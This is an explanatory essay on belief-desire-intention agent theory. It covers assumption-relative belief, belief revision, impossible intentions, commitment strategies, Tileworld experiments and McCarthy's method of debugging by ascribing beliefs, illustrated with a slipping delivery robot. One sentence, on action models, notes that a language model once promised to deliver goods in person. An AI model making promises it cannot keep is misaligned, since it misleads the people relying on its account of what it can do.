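For the robot, let *a* be the assumption that it started at the depot and that each turn of its wheels moved it exactly 0.5 metres. Let *p* again be the statement that it is at 20.0 metres. The table gives four situations in which the counter reads 40. In two of them, somebody set the robot down two metres too far along the corridor with its counter at zero.

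| Starting point | Average slip | True position | *a* | *p* | *a* → *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | none | 20.0 m | true | true | true |
| 0 m | 10% | 18.0 m | false | false | true |
| 2 m | none | 22.0 m | false | false | true |
| 2 m | 10% | 20.0 m | false | true | true |

The last column is true in every row, so the robot believes *p* relative to *a* in all four situations, each time on the same evidence. The first row is the only one in which the assumption guarantees that the belief is true. In the last row, the belief is true because two errors happen to cancel out.

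Beliefs reached by reasoning also depend on the assumption *a*. Suppose a program believes several things relative to *a*, and *q* follows logically from them. The program then also believes *q* relative to *a*, because knowledge in this sense extends to whatever follows from it. This guarantees that *q* is true if *a* is true. But if *a* is false, the conditional *a* → *q* is true whether or not *q* is, so *q* can be false even when every inference is sound.

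Inference can also increase the number of assumptions a belief depends on. The robot's belief about its position depends on *a*, and its belief that the door is at 20.0 metres depends on a second assumption, *b*, that the map is current. Its conclusion that it is at the door depends on both. Yet the program stores only "at the door" and records neither assumption.

Under the basic definition, an agent that learns its assumption *a* is false believes every proposition relative to *a*, even contradictory ones. Suppose the robot learns from the cleaning staff that its wheels have been slipping. In every situation that it still considers possible, *a* is false, so *a* → *p* is true for any *p*. The robot now believes, relative to *a*, both that it is at 20.0 metres and that it is at 5.0 metres.

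Moses and Shoham offer several related definitions of belief, and one might not be enough for an agent that has learned that its assumption *a* is false. One remedy is to add the condition that the agent must not know *a* to be false, so that a robot that has read the message no longer believes anything on the basis of *a*. Another is to let the agent fall back on what it knows without *a*, such as that its wheels have turned 40 times. The definitions agree as long as the agent has no reason to give up its assumption. They differ afterwards because the conditional covers only what follows from *a*, not what the agent should believe once it has discarded *a*.

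### What an observer can read off

So far the designer has chosen the assumptions. The warehouse worker who ascribes beliefs by watching the robot has no list of assumptions, but a recent theorem shows that she relies on something similar. In 1970, Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that Conant and Ashby's proof covered only some regulators. They prove a different result for all regulators, about the beliefs that an observer can consistently attribute to them.

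The theorem treats the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that move in steps. The agent's state *x* determines its action. The environment, in state *y*, responds by changing state and sending back a sensor value, and the agent then changes state. The observer chooses a good set G of acceptable pairs (*x*, *y*). For a thermostat, these might be the pairs in which the room is between 19 and 25 °C. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that the system never leaves once it is there. If such a set exists, the agent counts as a good regulator.

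An observer who has picked a regulating set can read beliefs off it with the rule

ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ R}.

When the agent is in state *x*, the observer takes it to believe that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with *x*. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update as a careful reasoner's would if she knew which action she had taken and what her sensors then showed, except that the agent may forget some of what she would remember. The agent also always believes that its goal is currently satisfied. The converse holds too, so if an observer can interpret an agent this way, with a model that matches the environment, the agent is a good regulator of that environment.

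For the robot, let *x* be the wheel count and let *y* record the robot's position and whether the floor is clean. For simplicity, suppose the robot stays where it is once the count reaches 40. The good set then contains every pair except those where the count is 40 and the robot is more than 40 centimetres from the door's centre. One regulating set contains the pairs where the floor is clean and the position in metres is half the count. An observer who uses this set and sees a count of 40 will say that the robot believes it is 20.0 metres along a clean corridor. The belief includes the state of the floor, although the robot has no entry for it.

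The guarantee covers only systems that start inside the regulating set. On the dusty morning the robot starts outside it, with a count of 0, a position of 0 metres and dust on the floor. Virgo and colleagues make no claim about the accuracy of beliefs in that case. But by their definition, if the pair (*x*, *y*) is outside R, then *y* is not among the states in ψ(*x*), so the belief that the observer reads off is false.

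The ascribed belief is false even before the robot moves. At the depot, the observer takes the robot to believe that it is at 0 metres on a clean floor, but the floor is dusty. The stored entry, "0 metres", is still true and becomes false only with the first slipping turn. An ascribed belief can be wrong earlier than a stored one because it includes assumptions that the designer never wrote down. It can also become true again, such as when somebody sweeps the floor and the robot returns to the depot and resets its counter.

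A false belief of this kind does not always lead to failure, because the observer has some choice of regulating set, and different sets give different beliefs. If any regulating set exists, there is a largest one, and the system stays in the good set indefinitely only if it starts inside the largest one. The ordinary dusty start is outside it, since the robot ends up pushing at the wall. But the start in the last row of the table, with dust and a two-metre head start, is inside it. An observer who used the largest set would say that the robot, at a count of 0, believes it is either near the depot on a clean floor or about two metres along on a dusty one, and in that row the belief would be true.

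A system needs very little to be attributed such a belief. Virgo and colleagues point out that their theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. An observer can attribute to it a complicated belief about its surroundings, but the belief never changes, and they see no need to take the interpretation seriously. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The delivery robot has beliefs of both kinds. Its belief about its position changes with every turn of the wheels, but no count of those turns will ever change the belief attributed to it about the floor.

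Virgo and colleagues call a sensor value "subjectively impossible" if it could not occur were the attributed beliefs and model right. A system never receives such a value inside its regulating set, but it might outside that set. If it does, their rule for consistent belief change puts no limits on what the agent may believe next.

### Why checking new readings may not help

Suppose the warehouse staff paint numbered markers at every metre of the corridor and give the robot a camera to read them. After 40 turns, the camera reads the 18-metre marker. This reading is true, and it contradicts the stored position of 20.0 metres.

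Many BDI programs would check the reading against their existing beliefs. A program that keeps its existing beliefs when a reading contradicts them would discard the only true reading of its position, a mistake that contributed to the loss of a lunar lander in 2023. It would still accept the range sensor's report of a flat surface, because that report agrees with its beliefs. Agreement with existing beliefs is a good guide to the truth only while most of those beliefs are true.

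Such a rule is still reasonable, because cameras misread numbers and a robot that believed every reading would keep revising its belief about where it was. When a marker reading disagrees with the wheel count by two metres, the camera is probably wrong if the floor is clean, so rejecting the reading is sensible, but if the floor is dusty, the wheel count is more likely to be wrong. The robot would have to know which kind of floor it was on to choose correctly.

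Formal theories of belief revision mostly start after this choice. Friedman and Halpern explain in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that these theories describe how an agent should change its other beliefs, as little as possible, once it has adopted a particular new one. Suppose the robot does accept that it is at 18 metres. It must then give up some other belief, because either it did not start at the depot, its wheels did not turn 40 times, or the turns were shorter than half a metre. In these theories, an agent chooses between such alternatives using a ranking of how plausible they are, and the robot's ranking would come from its designer. A designer who never thought of slipping would probably not have ranked it as the most likely explanation.

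The simplest program would overwrite 20.0 with 18.0. This corrects the position but keeps the rule of half a metre per turn, so the error starts growing again. After another 20 turns on the dusty floor, the entry is wrong by a metre.

A related theory, belief update, is meant for a changing world and explains a new observation by a change that could have led to it. Friedman and Halpern show that it selects the histories in which anything abnormal happened as late as possible, so it always explains an observation by a recent change. A robot that reasoned this way would go on trusting its wheels, because it would conclude that something had just pushed it back two metres, when in fact it had lost five centimetres at every turn.

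Both theories also treat an observation as a reason to believe only what was observed. Friedman and Halpern consider this a strong assumption. In their example, a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston might also conclude that Nepal has cable television. An engineer can likewise learn from the marker both where the robot is and that its wheels are slipping. The second fact is more valuable because slipping affects every later position, but the robot can infer it only if somebody has given it a way to represent slipping.

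Revision can work well when the agent has that kind of background knowledge. In Rakow's example, our car can move forward one step before deciding about the turn. At close range its colour sensor works, so a car that looked red now looks blue. The program also includes the rule that a car's type never changes. This excludes the possibility that a fast car has become a slow one, so our car concludes that its earlier reading was wrong. It then drives straight on and avoids the collision.

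The belief that a car's type never changes is what Rakow calls a hard belief, one that an engineer or another trusted source gives the system and that every belief it forms must satisfy. This one is true and helpful, but Rakow notes that a system can be certain of a hard belief that is false in the world it operates in. For example, the delivery robot might hold as a hard belief that each turn of its wheels moves it half a metre. If it then started at the depot, turned its wheels 40 times and travelled 18 metres, no camera reading could lead it to believe all three of those facts. It would have to doubt the camera, the counter or the starting point, even though all of them were right.

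Often the agent has observed nothing that contradicts its belief. Friedman and Halpern describe an engineer who tests a circuit by setting its inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Even if every test passes, she doesn't know that the circuit is free of faults, since a fault might appear only with a combination of inputs she hasn't tried. Similarly, a year of successful deliveries on clean floors doesn't show how reliable the wheel count will be on a dusty floor.

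Adding sensors helps only if they do not depend on the same assumption. Suppose the designer fits a second counter to another wheel and has the program accept the position only when the two counters agree. Suppose also that dust makes each counter wrong on one trip in 100. The same dust lies under both wheels, so when one slips, the other usually does too. Both counters then read 40, and the program accepts the wrong position. This happens on nearly one trip in 100, about as often as with a single counter. If the errors were independent, both counters would be wrong on only one trip in 10,000.

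## How can an agent intend something it cannot do?

An agent can intend something impossible because the rules for its intentions refer to its beliefs, which can be false. Suppose builders brick up the delivery robot's side door overnight and plaster over the bricks, closing its only way into the packing room. In the morning the floor is clean, the wheels grip, and the robot stops at exactly 20.0 metres. Its map still shows a door there, and its range sensor detects a flat surface, as it would if the door were closed. The robot therefore turns and pushes, intending to enter the packing room.

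This time the robot's belief about its position is true, but it has an impossible intention, meaning one that no action available to it in its situation can fulfil, whatever it believes. On the dusty morning the robot could still have got into the packing room by driving two metres further, but now it is already in the right place and nothing it does will get it in.

### What the theories rule out

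Bratman held that a person's intentions should be consistent with her beliefs, so that she could carry out all her plans if her beliefs were true. He also noted that she can rationally intend something without believing that she will do it, but not while believing that she won't. For example, a forgetful woman may intend to post a letter on her way home while doubting that she will remember, but she can't sensibly intend to post it in a box that she believes the council has removed.

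Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, puts the two halves of this asymmetry in symbols. A logic of rational agents should include the law

Intend(φ) → ¬Bel(¬φ),

so that an agent never intends what it believes to be impossible. It should not include the law Intend(φ) → Bel(φ), because that would forbid the forgetful woman's intention. Whether φ is in fact possible does not come into either formula.

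Logicians have built this requirement into their systems in several ways. They represent an agent's beliefs by a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be if its beliefs were true. The agent believes φ if φ is true in every world in the set. A second set represents its goals, the desires it has chosen to pursue, and a third represents its intentions. A realism constraint connects the three sets. Cohen and Levesque used a constraint called realism in *Intention is choice with commitment*. Rao and Georgeff (1991) replaced it with strong realism in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* and later added a weak version.

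| Constraint | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Bel(φ) → Goal(φ); Goal(φ) → Intend(φ) | Whatever the agent believes is also among its goals and intentions. |
| Strong realism | Intend(φ) → Goal(φ); Goal(φ) → Bel(φ) | The agent pursues an outcome only if it believes that the outcome is open to it. |
| Weak realism | Intend(φ) → ¬Goal(¬φ); Intend(φ) → ¬Bel(¬φ); Goal(φ) → ¬Bel(¬φ) | The agent pursues an outcome only if it does not believe that the outcome is ruled out. |

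Realism sounds odd because it turns beliefs into goals. Under realism, an agent chooses among the worlds it considers possible, so anything true in all of them is also true in the ones it chooses. Rao and Georgeff objected that an agent would then acquire goals it doesn't want. For example, a patient who wants a filling and believes that fillings always hurt would also have the pain as a goal.

In strong realism, φ stands for a statement that some outcome is possible. Rao and Georgeff treat each world as a tree with one past and many futures, in which the branches are the choices open to the agent. They write optional(◇p) to mean that at least one branch eventually leads to p. An agent that intends p must believe optional(◇p), but need not believe it will ever reach p. The forgetful woman can intend to post her letter because she believes that one of her possible futures includes posting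 it.

All three constraints rule out intending something the agent believes is impossible. Let p be the statement that the robot is in the packing room, and suppose the robot believes that p will never be true. Under realism, "never p" becomes one of its goals, and since goals must be consistent, "eventually p" can't be another. Strong realism requires the robot to believe optional(◇p), which it doesn't. Weak realism forbids the intention directly.

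None of the realism constraints rules out intending the impossible, because they compare the agent's belief, goal and intention worlds with one another and not with the actual world. Because of the bricks, no branch in the actual world leads the robot into the packing room. In the one world compatible with its beliefs, a branch runs through the door. Removing every branch of that world except the one the robot wants gives its goal world, which can also serve as its intention world.

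To exclude impossible intentions, a logic needs the further axiom Bel(φ) → φ, which makes every belief true. If the robot intends p, strong realism implies that it believes optional(◇p), and the new axiom implies that this belief is true. Rao and Georgeff call an agent with this property competent, a term they took from Cohen and Levesque. They admit that real agents would find it hard to meet this requirement, because it covers beliefs about whether their intentions will succeed.

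### Which robots stop pushing, and when

Cohen and Levesque built their account of intention on the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal p if it wants p to become true, believes that p is not true yet, and will keep the goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. Rao and Georgeff instead wrote the persistence of intentions as separate axioms, so that a designer could choose among them. They described three strategies:

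- Under blind commitment, the agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded.
- Under single-minded commitment, it also gives up the intention when it no longer believes that success is an option.
- Under open-minded commitment, it keeps the intention until it believes that it has succeeded or no longer has the goal.

In symbols, the single-minded axiom is

Intend(inevitable(◇p)) → inevitable(Intend(inevitable(◇p)) U (Bel(p) ∨ ¬Bel(optional(◇p)))).

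Here "inevitable" means "on every branch", and "A U B" means that A stays true until B becomes true, if B ever does. The blind axiom has only Bel(p) after the U. The open-minded axiom has Goal in place of the second Bel.

Suppose four copies of the robot, which differ only in how they commit to an intention, start pushing at the wall at 9:00. At 9:10 the dispatcher cancels the delivery. At 9:20 a camera image leaves the robots unsure whether there is a door in front of them. At 9:30 the builders send a message that they have bricked up the door.

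| Robot | What releases it | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | Bel(p) or ¬Goal(optional(◇p)) | 9:10, when it loses the goal |
| Single-minded | Bel(p) or ¬Bel(optional(◇p)) | 9:20, when it begins to doubt |
| Persistent goal | Bel(p) or Bel(never p) | 9:30, when it believes the message |
| Blind | Bel(p) | not until it believes it is in the packing room |

The single-minded robot ignores the cancellation because it still believes that the door will open. If nobody had cancelled the delivery, the open-minded robot would have stopped at 9:20, since under strong realism it can't keep a goal it no longer believes is an option. The persistent-goal robot continues for ten minutes longer than the single-minded one because it can't stop until it believes that there is no way in, and doubting that there is one isn't enough. Cohen and Levesque also allowed for a relativized commitment,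 which the agent may drop when it believes that some further condition holds. A robot committed to the delivery only as long as the dispatcher wanted it could have stopped at 9:10.

Blind commitment also restricts what the robot can believe. The blind robot must keep its intention until it believes it is in the packing room, and strong realism allows the intention only while the robot believes it can get there. The robot must therefore keep believing that it can get there, so it can accept neither the doubt at 9:20 nor the message at 9:30. Rao and Georgeff later described blind commitment this way, as refusing any change to beliefs or desires that would conflict with the agent's commitments.

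Rao and Georgeff's logic also has an axiom against putting things off for ever, which requires an agent to give up every intention sooner or later. Under this axiom, a blindly committed agent must eventually believe that it has succeeded, which is the first theorem they prove about commitment. For the robot at the bricked-up door, that belief would have to be false. A blindly committed robot that always knew it was still in the corridor would push for ever and break the axiom.

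The other robots stop only because someone or something changed their beliefs or goals. Without input from the dispatcher, the camera or the builders, none of them would have had a reason to stop. The axiom against endless delay requires them to stop eventually, but it doesn't give them evidence that they should. A designer would have to add a rule for that, such as that a robot should doubt the door will open after ten failed pushes in a row.

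Rao and Georgeff prove that a single-minded agent will achieve what it intends, but their proof needs strong premises: the agent is competent, does only what it intends to do, and after each action still believes what it expected to believe at that point. They think it reasonable to expect the last of these "in a world free of surprises", a condition that the builders' work violated.

### Three sources of impossibility

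An action can fail because one of its preconditions is false. The robot's push requires a free arm. Suppose a strap has tied the arm to the robot's body, and the program infers from its last command that the arm is free. The robot can't untie the strap, so it can't open even a real door. Its action model is correct, because a push with a free arm would work, but its stored belief about the arm's current state is false.

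In other cases the preconditions are true, but the effector no longer has the effect recorded in the action model. Suppose the robot stands at a real door with its arm free, but the teeth have worn off a gear, so the motor turns without moving the arm. All the robot's stored beliefs about the scene may be true. The mistake is in the rule that pushing opens a shut door, which was correct until the gear wore out. Correcting the robot's position or its map would not help, though an agent that can relearn its action model might recover. An action model can also include an action the agent never had an effector for, much as Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, once promised to deliver goods in person.

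Errors in the action model can spread to the beliefs. Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, define a BDI programming language in which the program performs an action if its stored beliefs B entail the action's precondition. It then replaces B with

(B \ Φ⁻) ∪ Φ⁺.

According to the action model, Φ⁻ contains the facts that the action makes false and Φ⁺ those it makes true. After one push with the broken arm, a robot following this rule would delete "door shut", add "door open" and drive into the door, unless a sensor reading corrected the entry first. If driving forward then added "in the packing room", even the blind robot would stop, falsely believing that it had succeeded, as its axioms require.

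Rao and Georgeff's logic distinguishes between attempting an action and succeeding at it. Each step in the tree of possible futures is labelled as a successful or a failed action. They compare a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries, and note that the consequences differ in all three cases. The logic requires an agent to be aware that it has carried out an action, but not to be aware of whether the action succeeded. A robot that followed this logic could believe that it had pushed the door without believing that the door was open.

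An intention can also be impossible because the goal refers to something that doesn't exist. "Open the side door" was a sensible instruction until the builders removed the door. Repairing the arm or finding another route through the warehouse wouldn't help, because the building no longer has a side door. A goal can also have this defect from the start, for example if a clerk types "packing room 7" in a warehouse with only six packing rooms.

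Whether a goal has the defect may depend on how the designer describes it. "Get the parcel into the packing room" refers to a real room, so if the builders had left a second entrance, the robot could achieve this goal even though it couldn't open the side door. A robot committed only to entering through the side door would still fail.

Sardina and Padgham make the same point with an agent that wants to quench its thirst and sets out to buy soda. The shop has sold out of soda but has bottled water. An agent written in the older BDI language AgentSpeak may give up on quenching its thirst, and one written in another predecessor, CAN, may wait indefinitely for more soda. In the new language, the agent gives up on the soda and buys the water. It abandons a plan it can't continue only if another plan is ready to start. Otherwise it waits, in case the obstacle is temporary.

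This would help the delivery robot only after its beliefs had changed. The program treats a plan as blocked when it can't take the next step, for example because its beliefs don't entail an action's precondition. As long as the range sensor reports a flat surface and the map shows a door, the robot's beliefs entail that it is at a shut door with its arm free. The plan therefore isn't blocked, and the program doesn't look for the second entrance.

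### Why the clean-up step misses them

Rao and Georgeff's name for the clean-up procedure at the end of the BDI cycle, drop-impossible-attitudes, is a little misleading. The procedure has no direct access to the world, so it can only remove intentions that are impossible according to the agent's stored beliefs.

In practice it may not manage even that. The working version of Rao and Georgeff's system stored only simple facts about the present, without any "or" or "if". It could store "The door is shut" but not "There is no way into the packing room", which is a claim about every possible future. The program can recognise that there is no way in only if a programmer has decided in advance which simple facts count as evidence for it.

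In Sardina and Padgham's language the programmer writes this decision into the goal itself, in the form

Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f).

The agent tries to bring about φₛ by running the program P, and gives up if it comes to believe the failure condition φ_f. Suppose the designer of the delivery robot thought only of locks and made φ_f "the side door is locked". If the builders' message then added the true entry "the side door is bricked up" to the belief base, the robot would still keep the goal, because nothing connects that entry to the failure condition.

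The procedure can also remove an intention the robot could have fulfilled. If the builders bricked up the north door but their message named the side door by mistake, the robot would give up a delivery it could have made.

### How often an agent should reconsider

The robot might find its mistake if it reconsidered its intentions more often. Researchers have tested the value of reconsidering in Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent earns points by bringing tiles to holes. The experimenter sets the rate at which objects appear and disappear. If a hole vanishes while the agent is on its way there, the agent can no longer carry out its intention to fill it.

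In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared agents in a simplified Tileworld that changed at different rates. Bold agents carried out a whole plan before reconsidering it, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time re-examining plans that were still good. The cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner when a plan had become pointless or a better option had appeared.

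Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated and extended this work in a richer version of Tileworld. Her agents had to manage their fuel and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape. They screened out new options that conflicted with their existing plans, unless those options looked important enough to consider anyway. Pollack ran 51 trials of each combination of 14 degrees of commitment and 11 rates of change. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, and the agent took one tick to move one unit of distance.

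The most committed agent did better on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The advantage was small when the world changed slowly, grew as it changed faster, and then shrank again. It was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, there was usually enough time to consider everything, and scores varied a lot by chance. In the fastest, both agents failed at almost all their tasks. In between, commitment saved valuable time, but Pollack explains that missed opportunities also did more harm as the world sped up.

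Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, Pollack found no rate of change in the world at which the least committed agent performed best. She used a different method of commitment and more complicated tasks, so the rate at which weaker commitment becomes better, if there is one, may depend on such details. Both studies support the conclusion that an agent with limited time to think shouldn't reconsider at every step unless its world changes fast.

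The experiments are of limited relevance to the delivery robot because they varied how often the agents reconsidered and how fast the world changed, but not how accurate the agents' information was. If the robot reconsidered after every push, it would consult the same map and range reading, conclude again that it was at a shut door, and choose to push again.

Later researchers proposed that such a policy is optimal if the agent deliberates whenever doing so would change its intentions, and only then. By this standard, a robot that pushes at the bricks all day without reconsidering is behaving optimally, since its false beliefs would lead it back to the same intention each time. The standard measures how well the robot uses its thinking time, so a robot can meet it and still have an impossible intention.

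Other work concerned how an agent should revise its intentions once it has decided to do so. *Revising Conflicting Intention Sets in BDI Agents* (Shapiro, Sardina and colleagues, 2012) considers intentions that are possible individually but not together. In its example, a purchasing agent has $1,700 and intends to buy a Sony laptop, which may cost up to $1,700, and a printer, which costs between $300 and $500. If the laptop costs $1,500, the agent can't afford the printer. It could drop either purchase, but a better revision is to choose another laptop for at most $1,000, which leaves enough for the printer.

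Shapiro and colleagues compare such revisions by the environments in which each set of intentions would succeed. One set dominates another if it succeeds in every environment where the other does. The agent looks for a set that succeeds in at least one environment and that no other set strictly dominates. Among such sets, it prefers the one that keeps the most intentions. If it can also modify its intentions, it should change them as little as possible.

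This method could remove some impossible intentions before the agent wastes effort on them, but someone has to specify the environments. If the delivery robot's designer listed only environments in which the side door opens, the intention to go through it would succeed in all of them, and the robot would keep it. Shapiro and colleagues also do not settle when an agent should revise its intentions, which was the robot's original difficulty.

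### Risky intentions

A strict ban on intending the impossible can seem too cautious, since people often have good reason to attempt what may turn out to be impossible. A firefighter who doesn't know whether a door is blocked should still try to open it. Under strong realism she couldn't intend to open it, because the door doesn't open in some of the worlds compatible with her beliefs.

Fasli designed logics for agents like this, which she calls bold. A bold agent can adopt an intention even if it isn't achievable in every world the agent considers possible. This sense of "bold" is unrelated to how often an agent reconsiders. Fasli argues that different jobs need different agents, since a program that trades on a stock exchange has to take risks, while one that controls air traffic should avoid them.

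Weak realism already permits this kind of boldness, and Fasli added four logics that lie between realism and weak realism. They differ mainly in how closely they tie desires to beliefs and intentions. In one, the agent intends everything it desires, while in another it may intend something without desiring it in every world it considers. All four include Intend(φ) → ¬Bel(¬φ), so even a bold agent can't intend what it believes to be impossible. The robot that doubts whether there is a door may therefore keep pushing, but the one that believes the builders' message must stop.

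Fasli's logics answer the objection as to what an agent may intend, but they don't determine which risks are worth taking. In these logics an agent either believes something or doesn't, so a one-in-a-million chance and a 99% chance both count as "not believed impossible". Shapiro and colleagues mention that a quantitative method would be more flexible but would require the programmer to supply costs, rewards and perhaps probabilities.

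Suppose a push takes the robot five seconds, and waiting for a person to carry the parcel round takes 600. If a push has probability *q* of opening the door, it saves 600*q* seconds of waiting on average, so it is worth trying if *q* is more than 5/600, or about 0.8%. The robot should therefore push at least once even if it thinks there is probably no door.

The same numbers also show when the robot should stop pushing. Suppose it starts out thinking a door and a wall are equally likely, and a real door sometimes sticks but opens on nine pushes out of ten. After one failed push, the chance that there is a door falls from 50% to about 9%. After two it is about 1%, so the third push has a 0.9% chance of working and is just worth making. After three it is about 0.1%, and the robot should give up and wait.

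This robot can give up without any message from the builders because it treats each failed push as evidence. This works only because its designer allowed for the possibility of a wall. If the designer had set the probability of a wall at zero, the robot would attribute every failure to a sticking door, and after a thousand failed pushes it would still give the next one a 90% chance of working.

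## How does the intentional stance help find the fault?

Suppose the delivery robot keeps pushing at a wall on the dusty morning, and a warehouse supervisor who has never seen its code has to find out why. She could ask an engineer to go through the program line by line, but she could also start by asking what the robot would have to believe or want for its pushing to make sense.

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, recommended debugging in this way. He observed that people can often repair a program by first working out which of its beliefs is false. They then need to study the code only closely enough to find where the program keeps that belief and what produced it. Combined with Dennett's three stances, the method has six steps:

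1. Work out what a rational agent with the intended beliefs and desires would do in this situation.
2. Note where the machine's behaviour departs from that.
3. Keep assuming that the machine is rational, and list the beliefs or desires that would make its behaviour sensible.
4. Change the situation so that the candidates on the list would lead to different behaviour, and watch what happens.
5. Take the design stance, and trace how the program acquired the belief or desire that survives the tests.
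6. If a part has failed, take the physical stance towards that part.

The assumption of rationality in the third step does the most to narrow the search for the fault. If the supervisor decided that the robot was simply malfunctioning, she could explain why it was pushing at a wall, but the same explanation would fit equally well if it were spinning in circles, so she wouldn't know where to look. If she assumes the robot is rational, only a few explanations are left.

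### Four explanations for one push

A robot that knew where it was and wanted to deliver its parcel would drive on for another two metres. This one has stopped 18 metres from the depot and is pushing at a blank wall. The supervisor thinks of four possible reasons:

- It believes that it has travelled 20 metres.
- It knows how far it has travelled, but believes that the door is 18 metres from the depot.
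- It knows that it is facing a wall, but believes that walls open when pushed. This is less far-fetched than it sounds, since Flakey once treated a wall as an obstacle that would move.
- It wants to push this stretch of wall, perhaps because a technician forgot to delete a task for testing the arm.

Each of these would make the push sensible, so watching the robot for longer won't help her choose between them. She sets up three tests. In the first, she sends the robot to a charging point 10 metres from the depot. In the second, two workers lift the robot while it is pushing and set it down in front of the real door, without turning its wheels. In the third, she puts a partition across the corridor. The robot normally waits at an obstacle until someone clears the way.

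| Explanation | Trip to the charging point | Moved to the real door | Partition in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it has travelled 20 m | stops short | opens the door and drives in | waits |
| Believes the door is at 18 m | stops at 10 m | opens the door and drives in | waits |
| Believes walls open when pushed | stops at 10 m | opens the door and drives in | pushes the partition |
| Wants to push the wall | stops at 10 m | opens the door but stays in the corridor | waits |

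The robot stops 9 metres from the depot on its way to the charging point, drives in through the real door, and waits at the partition. Only the first explanation fits all three results.

The supervisor had to run these tests on the dusty floor. If someone had swept the corridor first, the robot would have stopped at exactly 10 metres and the supervisor would have ruled out the correct explanation. A test of a machine outside its design range has to preserve the conditions that took it there, which is difficult when nobody yet knows what they were.

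She now knows which belief is false, but not why. An engineer takes over and adopts the design stance, using the result of the charging trip as a clue. If the robot had started two metres behind the depot mark, it would have stopped at 8 metres, but it stopped at 9. The error was two metres after 20 metres and one metre after 10, so it grows with distance, and something must be going wrong with each turn of the wheels.

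The engineer puts a chalk mark on a wheel and repeats the trip. The wheel turns 20 times and the counter reads 20, so the counter works. When she rolls the robot along a clean mat by hand, one turn moves it half a metre, the distance used in the program. The remaining possibility is that the wheels are slipping. No part has failed, and she needs the physical stance only to explain why rubber slides on dust. If the wheel had turned 18 times while the counter reached 20, the robot would also have stopped at 9 metres, but she would have opened the counter.

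Sometimes none of the beliefs on the list is false. McCarthy gave an example from his own house, where the upstairs had become too hot. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but the valve was stuck. The fault was in an effector rather than a belief, so the repair required a plumber.

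Until the new valve arrived, the household switched off the whole system, let the house cool, and then let both floors warm up together. McCarthy pointed out that the system could physically have done this itself. But it had no belief that its valve was stuck, so it could not report the failure or work around it.

### When is it worth ascribing beliefs?

McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He considered it useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. This was his answer to people who would object that a heating system has no beliefs to be mistaken about.

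McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. But he admitted that this is of little use, because anyone can understand a thermostat without it. He held that ascribing beliefs is generally easiest for machines whose structure people know, but most useful for those whose structure they hardly know.

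His example of a useful case was a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. The people who maintain such a program often didn't write it. A user might complain that the system won't run his job. The system may believe that he doesn't want to run anything, that he has just had a turn, that he has used up his quota, or that his job needs something unavailable. A maintainer can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the program works inside.

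Ascribing beliefs and intentions can help even someone who has the complete program. McCarthy noted that a program's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe directly, and that simulating the program together with its surroundings might be a billion times too slow. The supervisor's three tests took one morning and required no simulation.

Which beliefs to ascribe depends on which faults we are considering. Three beliefs are enough to predict when a thermostat will switch on the heat. But McCarthy said that to allow for errors in the thermometer, he would ascribe a belief about the actual temperature. Similarly, "it thinks it is at the door" is enough to predict that our robot will push again, but the supervisor needed the more detailed "it thinks it has travelled 20 metres" to tell a wrong position from a wrong map.

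### Comparing ascribed beliefs with stored ones

The supervisor's tests were useful even though an engineer with a printout of the robot's database could have read the entry "20.0 metres" straight away. The printout shows only what the program has stored, and the program may be acting on something else.

Suppose on another morning the robot again pushes at the wall 18 metres from the depot, and the same tests again suggest that it believes it has travelled 20 metres. This time the printout gives its position as 18.0 metres and the door's as 20.0, and both entries are true. The ascribed belief differs from the stored one, so the fault must lie between the database and the action. For example, the push plan might be using a second copy of the position that another routine has corrupted. An engineer who checked only the entries would miss this fault, and better sensors would not fix it, because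 the main entry is already right.

When the ascribed and stored beliefs agree and both are false, as on the dusty morning, the fault arose before the belief was stored. The engineer should check the sensors, the map and the rules that turn readings into entries.

McCarthy described a related case, in which someone has cut the wires between a thermostat and its furnace. The thermostat registers that the room is cold, but the heat stays off. An observer who looked only at the furnace might conclude that the thermostat believes the room is warm enough. McCarthy preferred to say that it still knows the room is too cold, because this helps with the repair. If the thermostat has the right belief and the heat still doesn't come on, the obvious place to look is the wiring.

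A mismatch can also mean that the observer has ascribed the wrong belief. The engineer can check this by changing the stored entry. If the engineer sets the position to 5.0 metres and the robot keeps pushing, the pushing does not depend on that entry.

This check relies on McCarthy's point about statements of the form "it would not have happened if". When a skier falls, one instructor says he would have stayed up if he had bent his knees, and another blames his weight distribution. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that he fell because he didn't bend his knees. McCarthy thought they could agree because they shared a theory of skiing in which one factor can change while the others stay fixed. In the world itself, the factors may not be so separable. A BDI agent suits this reasoning unusually well because its designer has stored the beliefs as separate entries, so an engineer can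 change one and leave the rest alone.

### Agents that answer questions

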